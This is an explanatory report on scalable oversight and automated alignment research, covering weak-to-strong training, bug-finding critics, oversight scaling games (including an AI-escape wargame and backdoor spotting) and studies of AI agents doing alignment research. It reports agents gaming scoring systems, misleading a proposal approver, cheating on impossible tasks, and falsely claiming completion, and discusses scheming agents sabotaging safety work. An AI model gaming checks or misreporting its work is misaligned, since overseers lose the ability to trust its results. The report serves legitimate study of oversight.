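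The method that worked so well on text changes the target the student is trained to match. For the largest students, the target eventually consists of one quarter the supervisor's label and three quarters the student's own best guess. If the label is "no" but the student's prediction favors "yes", training pushes the student further towards "yes". This helps when the student is right and the label is wrong. The method also requires knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, so it suits yes-or-no questions and would be hard to use on long programs.

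Large language models probably already had the knowledge to answer many of the text questions better than their supervisors. Their training data contained huge amounts of human writing, which may have included similar questions, and the largest models could answer many of the questions after being shown a few examples. The supervisor only had to indicate which knowledge to use. Larger students were also less likely to copy their supervisor's mistakes.

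In chess, by contrast, larger students recovered less of the gap. Bad labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Smaller steps helped here because each student's supervisor was not much weaker than the student.

Burns and colleagues didn't know why predicting preferences went so badly, and listed the question for future research. The question matters because this task was the closest to how companies train their assistants. The researchers took the results as evidence that preference training would work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

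Even the good results may be too optimistic. The supervisors were small models, and large models trained on human writing have had a lot of practice imitating people but little imitating small models. They might therefore learn a human supervisor's mistakes more easily. The large models' training text also showed people doing similar tasks, whereas no text shows anyone doing work beyond human ability.

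*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traces similar limits to the quality of the weak model and to what the student is trained to optimise, and warns against training for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen this problem in practice. On the preference task, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but they could find that moment only by checking the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system.

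The setup may be their most useful contribution, because it needs no human judges and anyone with a small model and a larger one can get a score quickly. That also makes it a convenient problem to give to AI agents.

### Critics that find bugs

Superalignment's other well-known paper appeared shortly after OpenAI closed the team. McAleese and colleagues wanted critic models that could find subtle errors, so they paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that would rank highly.

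The critics caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model without the critics' training would have needed about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to match them on inserted bugs. On this task, six authors with a good method and a supply of labelled data achieved what would otherwise have required a far larger model.

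The evidence from tasks other than code is weaker than it looks. When a critic objected to ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", a second reviewer considered the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had already picked out as faulty, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

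The programs were short and lacked the connected files that make a 40,000-line change hard to follow. Reviewers working with critics reported fewer imaginary bugs than critics working alone, but more than unaided people did. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better model, because they considered it too expensive to collect separate training data with and without critics. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that critics might introduce consistent errors of their own.

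### What happens as the gap grows

None of these experiments shows how far ahead of its overseer a system can get before oversight fails. Four researchers at MIT tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. They rated the models like chess players, both for general ability and for skill in each role. With such ratings, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

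| Game | The guard's job | Estimated success against a system 400 points higher in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The rates fell further against stronger systems. For comparison, someone tossing a coin would get the result of a single debate right half the time. Engels and colleagues took their inspiration from industries with numerical safety standards, such as nuclear power, but none of their results comes near the American requirement that reactors damage their cores less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

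The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Recursive reward modelling and Leike's plan for automated research both depend on something like this. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps doesn't always help.

Suppose neither role has an advantage and both gain equally from general ability. In a single step, a guard facing an opponent 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time. Adding an intermediate system splits this into two steps with a 200-point gap each. Each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives the guard a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time, and a chain of four succeeds 52% of the time. Nesting, or adding intermediate systems, therefore helps only when the task already favours the guard,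 and too many steps reduce the benefit.

Debate did best because stronger judges won more often while stronger debaters didn't, though on one of the four sets of questions stronger judges hardly improved either. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid flaws more cleverly.

The games are only rough substitutes for real oversight. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and a model playing an escaping AI may behave differently from one that is trying to escape. The debate game also assumes that the debaters won't cooperate to fool the judge. The percentages come from curves fitted to matches between models that are now well out of date, and nobody has shown that the curves hold for current ones. The method is the more durable result, and researchers can use it to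 study whether the overseer or the system gains more as both improve, under any proposed form of oversight.

### Which methods reached released models

Preference training is the clear success. By 2024 McAleese and colleagues could write that the most capable systems in use were trained with it.

Anthropic partly replaced human feedback with AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmful answers. People write a short list of principles, and an AI system supplies the feedback, so they can change the principles without collecting thousands of new judgments. Khan and colleagues cite this paper for two released models, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2.1. AI feedback reduces the human labeling that supervision requires, but it doesn't establish that the AI is right about work that people can't check.

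Bodkin and colleagues report that debate and weak-to-strong training have no documented use in production. Burns and colleagues called their own methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend deploying them. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly difficult to monitor, which suggests that supervision may be getting harder.

### What an author list leaves out

*Constitutional AI* has 51 authors, more than the five papers in the first table combined, but that doesn't mean the method took more people to invent. Bowman and colleagues' paper on sandwiching came out a month earlier, and 41 of its 46 authors also appear on *Constitutional AI*. Anthropic was still a small company, so it seems to have credited a large part of its staff on both papers. OpenAI listed fewer authors on its papers from the same period and thanked other contributors at the end.

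Even the number of authors on a single paper can be uncertain. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate to three people, while *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) credits it to six, perhaps because a later version added names.

The short author lists understate the work behind these papers. Burns and colleagues used a family of models whose training compute varied by a factor of ten million, and a private dataset of the comparisons used to train ChatGPT. They thanked more than thirty people and the team that ran OpenAI's computing platform. McAleese and colleagues depended on contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who took about fifty minutes to write each critique. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments, which took more than a thousand hours.

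A team of ten inside a large laboratory therefore has advantages that an independent team of ten lacks. Many of the people who provide these advantages are capabilities staff, who build the models and training software for other reasons. This partly supports the view that small teams can be enough, because a laboratory needn't hire more people to do the same work for alignment. But a small team's output can collapse if the company stops sharing its models and software. Theoretical work is less exposed to this risk, as are experiments such as those at MIT, which ran on commercially available models.

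Published papers also don't show how many attempts failed. Suppose twenty groups of ten people each try a different idea, and five groups get a result worth publishing. Readers see five successes by fifty authors, but finding them took 200 people, because nobody knew in advance which ideas would work. Burns and colleagues are unusually open about their failed attempts. Their appendix lists at least five techniques that brought no improvement, including several that were standard elsewhere in machine learning.

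With that support, small teams have produced most of the field's main ideas and many of its first experiments. No team, small or large, has shown reliable oversight of a system much more capable than its overseers, so a laboratory can't tell from the record whether hiring more people would have made this possible.

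## Whether AI systems can replace missing researchers

In 2026 Anthropic used weak-to-strong experiments to test part of Leike's plan for replacing scarce researchers with computing power. The test used automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human help.

### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, using labels from a model one-eighth its size. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and had recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22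 an hour.

People had done a lot of work before the agents started. They chose the problem and both models, wrote the basic training code and built three sets of questions. They kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces and tried to remove shortcuts, for example by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data. Agents with these directions scored about four times the human result. Agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result.

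The comparison favors the agents because the humans spent only a week tuning old methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so even their legitimate methods were partly fitted to the test questions.

Other methods were cheating, and none of the researchers had predicted them. In mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and checking which version scored higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help unless the limit was very strict, because the agents used their submissions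 more carefully.

The researchers then tried two of the successful methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse at programming. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

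A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, produced a gain of half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, it had recovered 78% of the gap. The method estimates which of the weak supervisor's labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct many of the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, which is possible, since they tried only one way of asking the model.

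### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The researchers chose ten known problems, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

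The scoring was harder to game this time. Each problem had three to five tests, and the score for each test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the distance on two tests and none on a third would score zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

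The leading methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although the original models had only about two to seven billion parameters.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't see how their ideas performed in order to improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The researchers cost $150 an hour, while the agents' model use cost about $4 an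 hour, before the cost of chips.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but every run still drew on human ideas because it began with a review of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach from 2023. The agents were very good at refining existing knowledge, but people who think alignment lacks a sound basic approach wouldn't expect refinement to produce one. When Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more novel methods, the result did much better in a behavioural audit of power seeking and worse in one of sycophancy.

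A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the system that approved proposals. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

Another trial came closer to the situation Leike had in mind, in which a model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, while the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this same audit.

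### Two rejected papers

In both Anthropic studies, people decided in advance what would count as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of that decision to the agents. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. One question, about controlling the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment, while the other concerned a specialised kind of model for tables of data.

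The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computer set-ups, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so forecasts about what agents can't do deserve some caution.

The reviewers nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had repeatedly pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning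 the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either.

OpenAI's agents also do a lot of work under supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been trivial. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

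### Research without a score

Most research falls between improving a measured score and answering a question that nobody can test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats much alignment work as ordinary science. Researchers can't use a single number to establish whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right, but they can find evidence against it through further experiments. He is fairly optimistic about automating such work, partly because researchers can experiment on models much faster than biologists can on cells.

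He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include the first proposals for debate and recursive reward modelling, and the overall argument that a system is safe. People have a poor record of settling such questions, as philosophy and politics show. Chen and colleagues cite scalable oversight as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike the ten problems they studied. The April experiment covered the part of scalable oversight that researchers had already turned into a score.

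*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. It argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if they aren't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones those judges miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

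Combining the results is a separate problem. Suppose ten studies all fail to find scheming in a new model, and each would miss it half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is about one in a thousand. If they all depend on one assumption, with a 10% chance of being wrong and making every study useless, the chance rises to about one in ten. Studies by copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not notice which ones.

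In most sciences, later experiments would expose a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds a mistake in the safety research. Capabilities researchers can usually recover from being wrong, because a failed training run costs money and they can try again.

John Wentworth, who accused the field of looking for solutions where it is easy to look rather than where they are likely to be, also objects to handing the problem to AI. He argues that people who don't understand a problem are bad at outsourcing it, because they don't know what to ask for and can't tell a real solution from a plausible one. He considers convincing but wrong research more likely to cause failure than deliberate sabotage.

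Leike replied to such doubts that human researchers would face the same difficulty. But a laboratory usually has reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to solve the problem, and it may not have such reason with an AI system. Wentworth's objection matters most for supervising systems whose work nobody can check, and least for problems like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, where people already know roughly what they want.

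Carlsmith hopes to automate research in stages. Agents would first do the experimental work, including thousands of tests of oversight methods, and people would later use the best methods to check conceptual work. One such test would be a sandwiching experiment in which physicists from other fields used a model to reproduce recent string-theory results that the model hadn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, but they doubt that success on questions with known answers will show how well the methods work on questions without them. They also think existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

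### Checking a researcher that may be misaligned

All this assumes that the agents aren't working against their users. A scheming agent could sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas, and it would have the most reason to do so on work that might expose it. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a detective hearing an alibi. A long and consistent story is persuasive partly because the detective doubts that the suspect could have invented it. The same story would be weaker evidence from a much cleverer suspect, who could have made it up.

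He sees three possible solutions: the agents might not scheme, people might detect or prevent scheming, or people might get safe and useful work even from agents that scheme. He finds the last option frightening because people would have to judge the research entirely on its contents.

Current models' behavior on impossible tasks is not reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. These figures are much higher than the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues caught, probably because an agent with an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. The results suggest that agents may become less honest as research gets harder, which is where people most need their help, although cheating on a test isn't scheming and is often easy to spot today.

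As with nested oversight, errors can build up when each model helps check the next. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only 60%. An early mistake could be worse than this implies, because a misaligned model would help assess all its successors.

### How checking limits the gain

People therefore have to keep checking, and the time this takes limits how much automation can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and people must still do 10 of those days themselves. Even if agents finish the other 90 days' work instantly, the project takes 10 days, so it can't go more than ten times as fast. More generally, if h is the share of the work that people must do and agents do the rest k times as fast:

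Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share that people must do | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |

Once agents are fast, making them faster hardly helps unless people have less to do. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and it says computing power may become another.

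The human share of alignment research is unknown and probably varies a great deal. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Chen and colleagues had more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them, so they made each agent write a short paper before seeing its results. A second AI system then compared the paper with the code. This reduces the human share, but people have to trust the second system, which in that study was another copy of the same model.

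A laboratory under pressure could also cut the human share from 10% to 2% just by checking less. Research would then be up to five times faster according to the formula, which counts wrong results as progress.

Because of this limit, there is still a strong case for hiring. If people must do a tenth of the work, 25 alignment researchers with unlimited agents can do at most the work of 250 without them, while 100 can do at most the work of 1,000. The new staff would need good research judgment, however, which Kirgis and colleagues found the agents lacked.

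Slow experiments are a separate limit. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try about 150 methods in two days because each took half an hour to train. Some of the most worrying failures may appear only when a model works alone for days. If each test took a day, five agents working in parallel would need a month for 150 tests. Chen and colleagues list this as one reason alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

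### Faster on both sides

Leike acknowledged that agents able to do everyday alignment work can also speed up capabilities research. The difficulty, according to *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment*, is keeping alignment work in proportion to the rest of AI research. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI systems speed up capabilities research and another in which they speed up safety research. He most fears that the first loop will take off while the second is still limited by human labour. In *AI for AI safety*, he therefore argues for deliberately directing the work of the best models towards safety.

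The commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* who thought capabilities research had better measures of success also says it may be inherently easier to automate. If so, no amount of effort on automated alignment would remove the difference. The Anthropic studies show that some alignment problems can be scored too, but people had to find and build the scores first.

Outsiders need good evidence of how far automation has gone, and the evidence companies provide can be weak. In May 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions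 were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR criticized the argument for not considering how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of automation suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't take over research in any important field. The same model recovered 97% of the gap in April. The two findings are compatible, since a system can excel at a well-scored problem without being able to run a research programme. A single figure for "automation" would therefore be of little use in judging what AI systems can do in alignment.

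As agents do more of the work, how a laboratory divides them between alignment and other projects may come to matter more than how it divides its staff. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier has 100 alignment researchers and 900 others. Suppose it adds agents that do as much work as 9,000 people and assigns a tenth of them to alignment, the same share as its staff. Alignment then has the work of 1,000 people, with agents doing 900 people's worth. Hiring another 100 alignment researchers would raise the total to 1,100, while doubling alignment's share of the agents would raise it to 1,900.

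The need for people to check the work changes that result. If people must do 10% of alignment research, 100 alignment researchers can make full use of only 900 agents, and adding another 900 agents would produce research that nobody had properly checked. Doubling both the researchers and the agents would give 2,000 people's worth of checked work. If capabilities research has better measures of success and people need to do only 2% of it, the other 900 researchers could, with enough agents, do the work of 45,000 people. Beyond a certain point, a laboratory that added agents everywhere without hiring alignment researchers would speed up only capabilities research.

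Anthropic gives safety about 12% of the computing power used for research by AI systems, compared with 6% of its research computing overall. That share is not guaranteed to hold as the number of agents grows. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the chips allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.
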